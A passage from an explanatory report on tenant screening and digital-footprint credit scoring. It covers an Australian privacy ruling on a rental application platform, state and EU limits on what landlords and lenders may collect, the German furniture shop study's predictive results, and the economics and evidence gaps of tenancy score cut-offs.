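The ruling is not final. Mallesons reported in May 2026 that IRE had applied to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can uphold, change or cancel the decision. No outcome appears to have been published by early December. Gilbert + Tobin's commentary suggests one way the Tribunal might differ from Kind. In a recent privacy case about the retailer Bunnings, the Tribunal gave the business some latitude to decide what was necessary. That case concerned another part of the Privacy Act, so it is only a hint of how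 the Tribunal might rule here. For now, an adviser can cite Kind's reasoning but should mention the appeal.

### Applying the test to a score

A screening company could try to get around Kind's reasoning by saying that its function is to predict missed rent, and that it needs any item that improves the prediction. Kind did not have to decide this point, but her preference for narrow purposes suggests that she would resist the argument. She asked whether each item establishes an applicant's ability to pay or likely care of the property. A proxy such as a phone model establishes neither, even if people with cheaper phones pay late slightly more often.

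Device and session traces also raise a fairness problem. According to the guidelines that Kind quoted, it is usually unfair to collect personal information without the person's knowledge. Renters can see the questions on an application form, but few would guess that a website was recording how fast they scrolled.

Bank transactions are harder to judge. They can prove income and rent payments, which clearly concern ability to pay, but they also show where someone shops, worships or sees a doctor. Under a necessity test, a company could probably justify extracting the salary and rent payments but would struggle to justify keeping the rest.

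### Retention, breaches and other people's data

Unnecessary data can do harm even if it never affects a decision, because someone may steal it. The longer a company keeps the data, the greater the risk of theft.

IRE told Kind that it deletes a profile after 14 days of inactivity, unless the user pays for a subscription to keep it longer. It deletes unsuccessful applications after 60 days and successful ones after three years. These limits protect renters less than they seem to, because the agent may already have downloaded the application and its documents. A renter who deletes a 2Apply account must still ask each agent separately to delete any copies. Kind did not rule on whether these periods were lawful and left them to the reviewer.

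Breaches are a real risk, although few figures cover renting alone. Kind cites press reports of a 2022 breach at the estate agency Harcourts and of a researcher's warning in February 2026 that apps used by Australian agents had left millions of lease documents at risk. The warning does not prove that anyone took the documents. OAIC (2026) reported in *Large-scale data breaches on the rise* that notified breaches across all sectors were still increasing, including those affecting large numbers of people.

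The regulator has begun to check companies before anyone complains. Crotty (2026) reports in *Privacy crackdown puts handling of tenant data under scrutiny* that it examined the privacy practices of 60 businesses in January 2026, including rental and property firms. One common fault was a poor explanation of why staff were collecting information in person. In December, OAIC (2026) announced the first infringement and compliance notices under its new powers. It had deliberately included some high-risk businesses in the review, such as ones with earlier breaches, so the results do not show how common such faults are among letting agents.

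Applications also reveal personal data about people who are not applying. The dependants, referees and emergency contacts named on a 2Apply form may never learn that a platform holds their details, and the applicant cannot really consent for them. Online data can reveal even more about other people. Tenant Assured identified applicants' friends, and a bank statement may show who lends an applicant money or splits the bills.

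There is less evidence on whether scoring makes people guard what they do online. CHOICE's 29% were avoiding a form, not deleting posts or changing where they shop. Someone who knew that Tenant Assured counted the word "loan" would have had good reason to stop using that word online, and publicity about such products could have the same effect on people whom no landlord ever checks. This seems likely, but nobody appears to have measured it among renters or borrowers.

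### The landlord's case for more checks

Landlords reply that they have good reasons to ask for more. Some applicants forge payslips or use false names, and each extra document gives an agent another chance to spot a mismatch. Arrears can also cost a landlord months of rent. IRE told Kind that two years of employment history helps show whether someone will pay for the whole lease. It added that some applicants have several jobs or unusual sources of income and need extra documents to prove what they earn.

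Gilbert + Tobin thought Kind had given this side too little weight. She appeared to reject the idea that the disputed items could help assess risk over a longer period, and it was unclear how far she had considered the position of an agent who has to choose between several applicants. The firm also noted that she seemed to have received no evidence from agents or industry bodies about normal practice.

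Neither Kind nor IRE had figures on whether former bankrupts miss more rent than other tenants with the same income, which weakens both sides' arguments. A landlord would have a much stronger case for asking about an item if they could show that it predicts arrears well, even after accounting for income and references, but nobody showed that here.

Preventing fraud is a better reason for collecting personal data, but it mostly justifies careful checks on the preferred applicant. An agent can collect basic details from everyone, then verify that applicant's identity and income before signing the lease. This should catch most of the forgeries that checking everyone would, though it will occasionally lead to a late withdrawal. Collecting passport copies from every applicant may even make fraud easier, since a thief who breaks into the agent's files can use them to impersonate the people who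 were turned away.

A strict limit of two payslips could hurt applicants with irregular incomes, such as a freelancer who needs a year of invoices to prove a decent income. Letting these applicants volunteer more documents could help them, but in a tight market agents may come to expect the same from everyone.

### Australian limits on application questions

Australia's Privacy Act covered IRE because the company's turnover exceeded $3 million a year, but many estate agencies and application platforms fall outside the Act, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Applicants' protection therefore depends heavily on state tenancy laws, which vary.

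South Australia's law is the most directly relevant to online scoring because it bans landlords and agents from requesting social media information. They also may not ask about education or discharge from bankruptcy, or request unredacted financial statements. Queensland bans questions about legal action an applicant has taken, certain tenancy notices, and the history of their bonds or bank statements.

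Victoria used to take the same approach, with a list of banned questions that included requests for statements showing daily transactions. Since 31 March 2026, every application for a private rental must use a standard form, and agents may not add questions to it, according to Tenants Victoria's *Applying for a rental property*. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Less paperwork, more security* says the form covers only what an agent needs to assess the application and verify the renter's identity and capacity to pay. That description leaves out Kind's third category, the likely care of the property.

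A list of permitted questions is much better suited to new kinds of data than a list of banned ones. Under a ban, a landlord may ask for an applicant's shopping history until the law specifically forbids it. Victoria's rule already prevents this because shopping history is not on the form. Both approaches may still miss data collected without asking, such as the type of device an applicant uses, which a platform can record automatically. For that data, an adviser would probably have to rely on general privacy law.

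Victoria has already had to apply the new rule to 2Apply. Before it took effect, IRE's parent company, Reapit, announced in its *Victorian rental law updates* that it would remove the sections on pets, vehicles and background checks from the Victorian form, along with the agents' own questions. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Rent tech platform removes unlawful questions after taskforce intervention* (2026) reports that a state taskforce later found the platform still offered "optional" questions that agents could no longer lawfully ask, and that Reapit removed them after the taskforce raised the problem. An agent who asks for anything outside the standard form risks a maximum penalty of more than $62,700 for a company or $12,500 for an individual. Nicole Rich, the director of Consumer Affairs Victoria, warned, as Kind did, that renters may answer optional questions because they think it will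 improve their chances.

New South Wales is moving towards a similar system. Lauer (2026) reports in *AI, privacy, and rental applications* that the state's new rules should take effect in early 2027. They will introduce a standard form and prohibit requests for social media accounts, personal photos, and details about tattoos or children. Agents will be able to request passports and driving licences only from the successful applicant, as Kind recommended. The government proposed penalties of up to $11,000 for individuals and $49,500 for companies in *Minns Government introduces new laws to protect the personal data of renters*.

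The state also set out to close the gap for small businesses. One stated aim of the NSW Parliament's *Residential Tenancies Amendment (Protection of Personal Information) Bill 2025* (2025) is to apply the national privacy principles to businesses that handle tenancies. The state's official timeline, *Changes to rental laws*, does not yet list any of these limits as in force, so an adviser there cannot rely on them today.

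The state rules will probably do more for renters than Kind's decision, at least in the short term. Her decision binds only one company. She told other platforms that she expected them to follow it, but Przhedetsky (2026), in *Landmark privacy determination puts rent tech platforms on notice*, warned that they might not. Przhedetsky and her colleagues had found that application platforms let agents request more than 50 types of information. She also argued that collecting less information can help prevent discrimination, which is difficult to prove after it has happened.

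### European limits on credit and rental data

The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose for which it is processed. The principle covers landlords, lenders and screening companies, and it applies to data they observe as well as answers people type in. The UK kept the principle after leaving the EU, so it also applies to referencing firms there that read applicants' bank transactions.

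Since 20 November 2026, lenders in the EU have also had to follow more specific rules under the Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225. They must check whether a borrower can repay, using information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances that is "necessary and proportionate" to the loan. They may obtain this information from the borrower and from relevant outside sources, but social networks "shall not be considered an external source". Lenders may not use special categories of data, such as health, religion or political opinions, for the assessment.

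A lender that reads a borrower's posts to decide on an ordinary personal loan would therefore break this rule. The rule is less clear on device traces, because the directive does not mention them. A lender would have to argue that the model of someone's phone is information about their financial circumstances and that the lender needs this information, and neither claim looks easy to defend. Bank transactions fit the wording much better, as long as the lender takes only what it needs. Each member state implements the directive through its own legislation, so an adviser should check the national version.

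The directive does not cover mortgages, which fall under a separate 2014 law. That law also limits lenders to necessary and proportionate financial information, but it does not mention social networks. The directive does not cover ordinary home rentals either, because a tenant who pays rent is not borrowing money, and the directive excludes leases that give no right or duty to buy. An EU landlord who searches an applicant's social media is therefore subject to the GDPR and to national tenancy or equality law, not to the new credit rule.

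Equality law, like privacy law, can sometimes limit what a landlord may ask an applicant. The Irish Times' *Property firm told to stop demanding tenants disclose financial information* (2026) reports that Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission ordered the landlord MKN Properties Group to stop demanding financial information from tenants on forms for the Housing Assistance Payment, a public rent subsidy. It also awarded €7,500 to the man who had challenged the practice. The Commission found a breach of the Equal Status Act, so applicants who are questioned more closely because they receive a subsidy may have a claim even if nobody has tested the questions under privacy law.

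## Predicting missed payments from online traces

Landlords and lenders have a stronger case for collecting unusual data if it predicts who will pay. The best evidence on digital footprints comes from a German online shop that sold furniture on credit. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) found that ten simple traces, such as a customer's device and email provider, predicted unpaid invoices about as well as a credit bureau's score did. The customers and debts were real, but the average order was about €320 and payment was due in 14 days, a much smaller and shorter commitment than a lease or a mortgage.

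### How past cases become a score

Anyone building a score must first choose an outcome to predict. The furniture shop sent its goods with an invoice, then up to three reminders if the customer did not pay on time. If the customer still did not pay, the shop passed the claim to a debt collection agency, on average three and a half months after the order. Berg and colleagues counted this transfer as a default. The agency later recovered the full amount in about 40% of cases, so many of the "defaulters" eventually paid.

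The company next collects past cases whose outcomes it knows. Apart from the outcome, each record should contain only what the company knew when it made its decision, because that is all it will know about a new applicant. The records cover only people it accepted, since nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have paid.

The company then fits a model to these cases. Berg and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome that either happens or does not:

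p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the predicted probability of default and e is a constant, about 2.718. Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as 1 if they used an Android phone and 0 if they did not, and k is the number of facts. Each b is a coefficient, the weight of the corresponding fact, except b₀, which is the value of z when every x is 0. The sum z can be any number, and the first line converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A computer finds the coefficients that make the known outcomes most probable.

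A positive coefficient raises the predicted risk. A coefficient of b multiplies the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of payment) by e^b. In the German data, a typing error in the email address has a coefficient of 1.66, which multiplies the odds by more than five.

A lender can use the probability directly, as the shop did, or turn it into points. A common method adds a fixed number of points each time the odds of payment double. Suppose 600 points means odds of 50 to 1 that the applicant will pay, and every 20 extra points double the odds. A score of 620 then means 100 to 1, and 580 means 25 to 1. The points contain no more information than the probability, and an adviser cannot interpret them without knowing the scale.

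Finally, the company tests the model on cases it has not seen, because a model can pick up accidental patterns in old cases that will not recur, a problem known as overfitting. Berg and colleagues randomly split their data into halves, fitted the model on each half and tested it on the other, and repeated this 100 times. They also fitted it on purchases up to February 2016 and tested it on purchases from August to December.

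### Measuring how well a score ranks people

The usual measure in such a test is the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen payer above a randomly chosen non-payer. For example, a test might include three customers who paid, with scores of 80, 70 and 50, and two who did not, with scores of 60 and 40. There are six ways to pair a payer with a non-payer, and the payer has the higher score in all of them except the pair where the payer has 50 and the non-payer has 60. The AUC is therefore five out of six, or 83%.

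Berg and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an AUC of 60% is desirable when a lender has little information, and 70% or more is the goal when it has a lot.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. If a model doubled everyone's predicted risk, the order would stay the same and so would the AUC, although the probabilities would be badly wrong. A vendor that quotes an AUC should also be able to show how its predicted default rates compared with the actual ones.

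### Ten traces at a furniture shop

Berg and colleagues studied 270,399 purchases between October 2015 and December 2016, all by customers whom the shop had allowed to pay by invoice. The shop used two credit bureaus. One confirmed that the customer existed and had no recent bankruptcy. The other scored customers on their loans, credit cards and payment of bills, and had enough information to do so for 254,819 of the purchases. Of these scored purchases, 0.94% ended in default.

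The shop could record all ten traces at almost no cost. The table gives default rates for customers with a bureau score.

| Trace | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop computer: 0.74% | Mobile phone: 2.14% |
| Operating system | Apple's iOS: 1.07% | Android: 1.79% |
| Email provider | T-Online: 0.51% | Yahoo: 1.96% |
| Route to the site | Affiliate link, such as a price comparison site: 0.64% | Paid advertisement: 1.11% |
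| Time of purchase | 6 p.m. to midnight: 0.85% | Midnight to 6 a.m.: 1.97% |
| Do-not-track setting | On: 0.88% | Off: 0.94% |
| Customer's name in email address | Yes: 0.82% | No: 1.24% |
| Number in email address | No: 0.84% | Yes: 1.41% |
| Name or postal address typed in lower case | No: 0.84% | Yes: 2.14% |
| Error in email address at first attempt | No: 0.88% | Yes: 5.09% |

The difference for the do-not-track setting could easily be due to chance. Most of the other differences are large in relative terms, but even among customers who mistyped their email address, the strongest warning sign, about 95% paid before the shop called in debt collectors.

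Together, the ten traces ranked customers about as well as the bureau score did.

| Model | AUC on the data used to fit it | AUC on unseen cases | AUC on later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau score | 68.3% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Digital footprint | 69.6% | 68.8% | 69.2% |
| Both | 73.6% | 72.8% | 73.9% |

The footprint's 1.3-percentage-point lead over the bureau score was only weakly significant and nearly disappeared when the researchers tested the model on later months. It is therefore safer to say that the footprint matched the bureau score than to say it did better.

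The bureau score and the digital footprint together predicted missed payments clearly better than either did alone, because each added information the other lacked. Their correlation was only about 10%, so they often disagreed about the same customer. A bank's own records seem to add more than the footprint does. In two sets of German consumer loans that Berg and colleagues use for comparison, the banks' internal ratings had AUCs 8.8 and 11.9 points higher than the bureau score alone, while adding the footprint to the bureau score raised the shop's AUC by 5.3 points.

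Fraud does not explain the result. About 9% of the defaults were fraud cases, and removing them lowered the footprint's AUC only from 69.6% to 69.1%.

### Two shoppers compared

Anyone can use the published coefficients to calculate a customer's risk from the footprint alone. For example, two shoppers might both have bureau scores, type carefully and leave the do-not-track setting off, but differ in device, email address, route to the site and hour of purchase.

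| | First shopper | Effect on z | Second shopper | Effect on z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −4.92 | | −4.92 |
| Device | Windows desktop | 0 | Android phone | +1.05 |
| Email provider | T-Online | −0.40 | Yahoo | +0.75 |
| Name in address | Yes | −0.28 | No | 0 |
| Number in address | No | 0 | Yes | +0.26 |
| Route | Price comparison site | −0.49 | Paid advertisement | 0 |
| Hour | 3 p.m. | +0.08 | 1 a.m. | +0.79 |
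| Total (z) | | −6.01 | | −2.07 |
| Predicted risk of default | | 0.24% | | 11.2% |

The zeros mark the categories the model compares the others with. For the second shopper, the formula gives a risk of 1 / (1 + e^2.07), or 11.2%, about 46 times the first shopper's. On the points scale described earlier, the first shopper would score about 661 and the second about 547.

The shop refused payment by invoice when the predicted default risk was above 10%, a limit based on its profit margin. If it had relied on this model alone, it would have refused the second shopper. Without the number in the email address, the predicted risk would have been 8.9% and the shop would have allowed payment by invoice. In practice the shop also used the bureau score, so it could still have accepted the second shopper if they had a good credit history.

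Even at 11.2%, about 89 in every 100 such shoppers would have paid. That estimate may be inaccurate, because the model adds up effects that it learned separately and few real customers combine all these traits. For example, only 3% of purchases took place between midnight and 6 a.m.

### Why the traces predict payment

Some traces are probably proxies for income. Berg and colleagues cite research that found that owning an Apple mobile device is one of the best signs that someone is in the top quarter of earners. A T-Online email address came with a paid internet package, while Yahoo and Hotmail addresses were free.

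Other traces look more like proxies for habits. Someone who arrives from a price comparison site may have planned the purchase, while someone who clicks on an advertisement at one in the morning may be buying on impulse. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not measure self-control.

The researchers tried to separate the traces most likely to reflect income from the rest. The customer's device and choice between a paid and a free email provider, which made up the first group, predicted missed payments with an AUC of 61.0%. The remaining traces reached 67.4%, mostly because there are more of them. The researchers had no data on customers' incomes, so they could not check how much of the prediction came from income.

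Default rates for individual devices suggest that income does not fully explain the link between device and default. Customers who ordered on an Apple tablet defaulted in 0.79% of cases, compared with 1.80% on an iPhone and 1.11% on an Android tablet. If only the price of the device mattered, iPhone customers should have defaulted less often than those with Android tablets.

The coefficients on the online traces barely changed when Berg and colleagues controlled for age, gender, order size, product type, month and region. The traces were therefore not just substitutes for these variables, although this does not rule out gaps between protected groups.

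Lenders have long judged character from small signs. Wang (2019), in *Discussion of "On the Rise of FinTechs"*, showed credit evaluations from the 1930s that recorded gaps in a person's teeth and occasional drinking. The furniture shop's signs are almost as odd, but researchers have tested them against payment records.

### Customers without a bureau score

The remaining 15,580 purchases came from customers whom the credit bureau could not score. They defaulted more often, in 2.49% of cases, but the footprint ranked them about as well as it ranked other customers. On unseen cases, its AUC was 68.4% for these customers and 68.8% for customers with a score. On the data used to fit the model, its AUC for the unscored customers was 72.2%. This is direct evidence that online traces can distinguish between thin-file applicants by their risk of default.

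It does not show that more of them will get credit. The published version of the study also compares the six weeks before and after 19 October 2015, when the shop began to use the footprint. For most orders between €100 and €1,100, the shop also began using the bureau score that day, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Larger orders and orders from customers unknown to the first bureau are more informative, because the shop already used the bureau score for both.

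| Customers | Offered payment by invoice, before and after | Default rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| High bureau score | 90.0%, 90.9% | 0.84%, 0.88% |
| Medium bureau score | 85.2%, 87.7% | 1.82%, 2.14% |
| Low bureau score | 31.6%, 27.5% | 6.33%, 3.75% |
| No bureau score | 10.1%, 9.6% | 11.65%, 6.44% |
| All of these | 39.0%, 40.1% | 3.62%, 2.33% |

The shop clearly gained, since it offered credit to slightly more people and fewer of them defaulted. Customers with low bureau scores were less likely to get credit than before. The shop accepted almost the same proportion of customers without a score, but became better at choosing among them.

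That may understate the benefit to thin-file customers. The shop had previously judged customers without a score by the area where they lived, and it told the researchers that it could not have kept accepting an 11.65% default rate. Berg and colleagues think the shop would probably have stopped offering these customers credit without the footprint. That guess is reasonable but relies on the shop's account of what it would have done.

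The comparison has no control group, because the shop switched every customer to the new system on the same day. The researchers found no similar fall in defaults during the same weeks a year later, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

### When applicants learn the rules

Customers who do not know that a shop is scoring their email address have no reason to change it. If the second shopper found out, she could open a free Gmx email account in her own name, with no number in the address, visit a price comparison site and order in the afternoon from the same phone. Her predicted risk would fall from 11.2% to 1.0%, though she would be no more able to pay.

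If enough people altered these traces to raise their scores, the traces would stop predicting default, because payers and non-payers would look the same. Economists call this the Lucas critique, the argument that a pattern in past behaviour may break down once someone bases a policy on it. Until then, the score would favour people who knew how to raise it over equally reliable people who did not. The risk of gaming also gives companies a motive to keep their inputs secret.

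An online trace can still predict missed payments after its use becomes public if unreliable payers find it too expensive or too hard to copy. Buying a new iPhone is expensive, and giving up impulse shopping may be hard. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in the working paper version of *On the Rise of FinTechs*, point out that such traces could even become more informative if only reliable payers found them worth acquiring. At the furniture shop, the model worked as well in later months as in earlier ones, so there was no sign that customers were gaming it. But the data covered one shop over little more than a year, and a trick that spread through the whole credit market could have a much larger effect.

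The working paper also warns that people might hide their personality online to look creditworthy. It mentions a scoring model from the company Pentaquark that reportedly rejected people who wrote a lot about their souls on Facebook. In the published version, Berg and colleagues compare a well-managed footprint to the expensive suit that people once wore to visit the bank. People needed the suit for only one appointment, but a footprint is part of everyday life. Managing an ordinary credit score at least encourages people to handle their debts prudently, while changing email provider does not make someone a better borrower.

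There is evidence that borrowers respond to scores. According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), a survey in Kenya and Tanzania found that qualifying for a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Nairobi, reports that borrowers change SIM cards to cope with their debts, which could separate them from their earlier phone records. It cites default rates of up to 40% on digital loans and says lenders have responded with more scoring and new data sources.

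Lenders can try to allow for gaming in advance. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* describes an experiment in Kenya in which an app recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to the results, giving them a reason to change their behaviour. Models that took account of how hard each behaviour was to change classified people more accurately than standard ones. The participants were competing for app payments rather than loans, and a lender would need a good estimate of how hard each behaviour is for its own customers to change.

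Some responses to scoring may benefit both borrowers and lenders. Ghosh, Vallee and Zeng (2021) found that firms that made more use of cashless payments were more likely to get a loan, and got larger loans at lower interest rates. They argue that firms adopt cashless payments partly to stand out from those that do not. Unlike a new email address, a payment record gives the lender verifiable information about the business. But these results concern loan offers to firms, so they do not show whether people pay their debts.

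### Phones, purchases and bank transactions

Berg and colleagues list several companies besides the furniture shop that use such traces, although they call their evidence anecdotal. Klarna, a large European payment company, uses the time of day in its scoring model and says it collects device type, email provider and screen resolution to decide which payment methods to offer. Kreditech, a German lender, has looked at the fonts on an applicant's computer and whether the applicant copies and pastes answers.

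Close replications with the same ten traces are hard to find. Most later studies use richer data, and their predictive results are generally encouraging. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) summarises work by Björkegren and Grissen, who found that mobile phone call records predicted repayment of very small loans in Latin America. It calls the method directly portable to East Africa because lenders there can get the same kind of data. That seems too confident, since the same calling habits may relate to repayment differently in another country.

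*Risk, Data, Alignment* describes a study by Shema at a telecoms company in Rwanda, in which records of airtime top-ups alone predicted missed payments about as well as a much wider set of customer data. If that result is common, much of the other data would probably fail a necessity test.

*FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues, 2026) used data from a large Mexican lender and found that purchases through a delivery app were effective at predicting which borrowers without a credit history were creditworthy. A model that predicted default produced similar profits to one that predicted the lender's profit.

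*Leveraging Transactional Data for Micro and Small Enterprise Lending* (2024) reports on two Indian companies, one that lends to small shops and one that provides credit to platform workers. Transaction data predicted about as well as credit history, and combining them could work better than using either alone. The furniture shop's results showed the same pattern, but the Indian companies' use of payment records is closer to what UK referencing platforms do with bank records, although the loans were for work or business and not for rent.

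*Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) tests models that use only device data, online shopping data and basic demographics. Because its dataset is synthetic, this benchmark cannot show how well such data predicts whether real people will pay.

The evidence that alternative data leads to more approvals is mixed. In *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael compared a major online lending platform's decisions with those a traditional model would have made. Under the traditional model, applicants would have been 70% more likely to be rejected, and those approved would have paid more interest. The people who gained most had low credit scores and short credit histories but were unlikely to default. As with Freddie Mac's results, though, the gain may not extend to device traces.

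Across the industry, the change seems much smaller. In slides on the Mexican study, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2025) say that online lenders still rely on conventional credit bureau data and have not substantially expanded credit to traditionally excluded people. A lender whose model works for thin-file applicants may still prefer applicants with a credit file.

Getting a loan does not always help the borrower. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites a study of M-Shwari, a Kenyan mobile loan product that 34% of eligible people took up. Digital loans made borrowers about 6 percentage points less likely to go without essentials after a loss of income, but default rates as high as 40% on Kenyan digital loans suggest that many other borrowers end up in trouble.

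### From a 14-day invoice to a lease or mortgage

Wang found the furniture shop study convincing but doubted that its results would hold for long-term loans. Each customer owed the shop one small sum, so probably few defaulted because they could not afford it. Larger orders were, if anything, slightly less likely to end in default. The footprint may therefore have been better at identifying people who were careless or unwilling to pay than people who were short of money.

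A tenant has to pay a much larger sum every month. Many tenants who fall behind have presumably lost work, become ill or separated from a partner. A typing error on an application form is weak evidence of whether any of these will happen during the next year.

Berg and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the footprint also predicts default on other debts. They examined 17,646 cases in which a customer returned to the shop and the shop obtained a new bureau score, on average 450 days later. For each percentage point by which the footprint's predicted default risk had exceeded the bureau score's, the bureau score later fell by an average of 0.76 points out of 100. Unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the middle, but the fall was still about 0.28 points after allowing for this, so the footprint had contained information about these customers that the bureau score reflected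 only later.

This argument works well for ordinary bank loans, because bureau scores are known to predict default on them. It is weaker for renting, since Wu and colleagues found no evidence that credit scores predict whether people pay rent. The evidence also covers only customers who returned to the shop, who may differ from those who did not.

The sample is another problem, because the shop had already turned away the customers it thought most likely to default. Berg and colleagues argue that this makes their result conservative, since it is harder to rank people once the most obvious risks are gone. They may be right about the AUC. But the predictions could be different for the customers the shop refused, a possibility Wang raised. The study also leaves out customers who chose to pay upfront. A landlord who scores every applicant would be applying the model to kinds of people missing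 from the data it was built on.

Some of the traces would also lose their meaning on a rental form. If the letting agent sends everyone the same link, as with 2Apply, the route to the site doesn't distinguish one applicant from another. Buying a lamp at 1 a.m. may be a sign of impulsiveness, but someone who applies for a flat at that hour may have just finished a late shift or be trying to get in before other applicants. A screening company would have to fit new coefficients to the outcomes of real tenancies instead of copying the shop's.

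Mortgage lenders, by contrast, usually check applicants' income, debts and savings, so knowing the model of their phone, as a proxy for income, would probably add little. Traces that reflect habits might add more, but a lender would have to follow borrowers for years to find out, and by then many of them would have changed their phones and perhaps their habits.

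## Choosing a cut-off and deciding on an applicant

A score only ranks applicants, so someone has to choose a cut-off. A stricter cut-off spares the landlord more arrears but also turns away more people who would have paid.

In an invented example, a large landlord has 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom would fall seriously behind with the rent. The landlord refuses the 200 with the worst scores, 30 of whom would have fallen behind. The other 170 would have paid, and these false refusals make up 85% of all refusals.

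The score in this example is reasonably good. It identifies 30 of the 50 future arrears cases and reduces the share of tenants who fall behind from 5% to 2.5%. Most of the refusals are still mistakes because reliable applicants outnumber unreliable ones by 19 to 1. The landlord refuses fewer than one in five reliable applicants, but that is still more than three times the total number of unreliable applicants.

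### What a stricter cut-off costs, and whom

The table continues the invented example with other cut-offs for the same score.

| Applicants refused | Would have fallen behind | False refusals (share of refusals) | Arrears among accepted tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 38 (76%) | 38 of 950 (4.0%) |
| 100 | 20 | 80 (80%) | 30 of 900 (3.3%) |
| 200 | 30 | 170 (85%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |
| 400 | 42 | 358 (90%) | 8 of 600 (1.3%) |

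Raising the number of refusals from 100 to 200 avoids ten more arrears cases but adds 90 false refusals. Raising it from 200 to 400 avoids another 12 arrears cases but adds 188 false refusals. These figures imply an AUC of about 78%, which is higher than any model achieved at the German furniture shop, so a real tenancy score could easily perform worse.

A landlord can calculate where to stop. Let p be an applicant's risk of serious arrears, L the landlord's loss from such a tenancy, and V its loss from turning away a good payer. Refusing saves the landlord money if the expected loss from accepting is larger than the expected loss from refusing:

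p × L > (1 − p) × V, or equivalently p > V / (V + L)

Suppose serious arrears cost the landlord $6,000, and turning away a good payer costs $300 because the flat stands empty a little longer. The landlord should then refuse anyone whose risk is above 300 / 6,300, or 4.8%. In the table, the 200 applicants whom only the strictest cut-off refuses have an average risk of 6%, and the 600 it accepts have an average risk of 1.3%. This landlord would therefore use the strictest cut-off and refuse 400 people.

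The calculation leaves out what a false refusal costs the applicant, such as another application fee, a longer stay in temporary housing or a worse flat. If that comes to $1,000, adding it to V raises the limit to 1,300 / 7,300, or 17.8%. Only the 50 riskiest applicants, with an average risk of 24%, are above this limit, so refusals would fall from 400 to 50. However, the landlord has no financial reason to count the applicants' losses.

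A housing shortage makes this worse. When the next applicant is already waiting, V is close to zero, and a landlord who considers only its own costs will refuse people over very small risks. Landlords do face real losses, though, and an owner with a single flat and a mortgage may struggle to absorb a bad tenancy that a landlord with hundreds of tenants could treat as a business expense.

That small owner will turn away all but one applicant whatever the cut-off, so the score only affects which applicants are refused. In the example, choosing at random carries a 5% risk of serious arrears, while choosing from the 600 best-ranked applicants carries a 1.3% risk, a real but modest gain. If each landlord judges differently, a reliable person whom one refuses may succeed with the next, but if they all buy the same score, the same 170 people could be refused everywhere. Upturn makes a similar complaint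 about older kinds of records, arguing that screening companies turn credit, criminal and eviction histories into universal barriers to housing.

### Do tenancy scores predict tenancies?

The example assumed that the score works. The public evidence that real tenancy scores work is mostly advertising. Przhedetsky quotes RealPage, a US property software company, as saying that its AI screening goes beyond ability to pay and is about "the willingness to pay". This slogan is not evidence that the screening works, but RealPage could test the claim by checking whether the product predicts arrears among tenants who can all afford the rent.

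TransUnion's claim that ResidentScore predicts evictions 15% better than a general credit score is more specific, but still hard to use. If a credit score identified 40 of every 100 tenants who were later evicted at some cut-off, a 15% improvement might mean identifying 46. A landlord would also need to know how many reliable tenants they would reject at that cut-off using each score.

The CFPB's 2022 market report concerned tenancy scores built mainly on credit, eviction and criminal records. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB highlights accuracy problems in two reports on tenant background screening reports* (2022), the agency contrasted these scores with the "documented model risk management" found in financial services. It was not aware of any objective check of the tenancy models' predictions against real outcomes, or of any detailed description of their variables and weights.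 The agency relied on public information about 17 companies, so it could have missed private tests, but landlords and applicants could not have seen those either.

The CFPB also doubted that credit records are a good basis for screening tenants. It cited research suggesting that renters may pay their rent before their other debts. Someone who falls behind on a credit card to keep up with the rent gets a lower credit score, even though they are doing what a landlord would want. CDT went further in its 2023 comments to federal regulators, calling credit, criminal and eviction records all unreliable as screening criteria.

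No independent study published by early December 2026 seems to have tested how well a commercial tenancy score predicts the way tenancies turn out, whether the score used older records or online data. A vendor could do this without much difficulty by testing its score on past applicants, as Berg and colleagues did with shoppers, and reporting how many in each score band later fell behind on rent, for example by two months' rent within a year.

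The choice of outcome matters because eviction filings, the easiest outcome to collect, are a poor measure of tenants' behaviour. Landlords often file for eviction to press a tenant for late rent, and may do so repeatedly with the same tenant. *Which Information Matters?* (So, 2022) cites a study of Washington, DC, in which only 5.5% of evictions filed in 2018 ended with the tenant's removal. A model trained on filings would partly learn which landlords tend to file.

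### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

After a year, the landlord in the invented example knows that 20 of its 800 tenants (2.5%) fell behind on rent, but not how many of the 200 applicants it refused would have done so. If 30 of them would have (15%), the score works. If only five would have (2.5%), the refused applicants were no riskier than the accepted ones, and the score is worthless. The landlord's records would be the same in both cases, so it cannot use them to tell whether the score works.

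A vendor could truthfully advertise that 97.5% of the tenants approved with its score paid their rent, but that would not be evidence that the score had helped. An adviser should ask what share of tenants paid before the landlord started using the score.

Lenders also don't know how the people they refused would have behaved, but if another lender accepted one of them, the credit file may show whether that person repaid. Landlords can seldom check this way because rent payments appear in the credit files of only about 1.7% to 2.3% of US renters, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. Some modellers instead estimate the missing outcomes from accepted people with similar data, a technique known as reject inference. This assumes that refused and accepted people with the same data behave alike, which may not hold if the landlord turned some of them away for reasons the data does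 not record.

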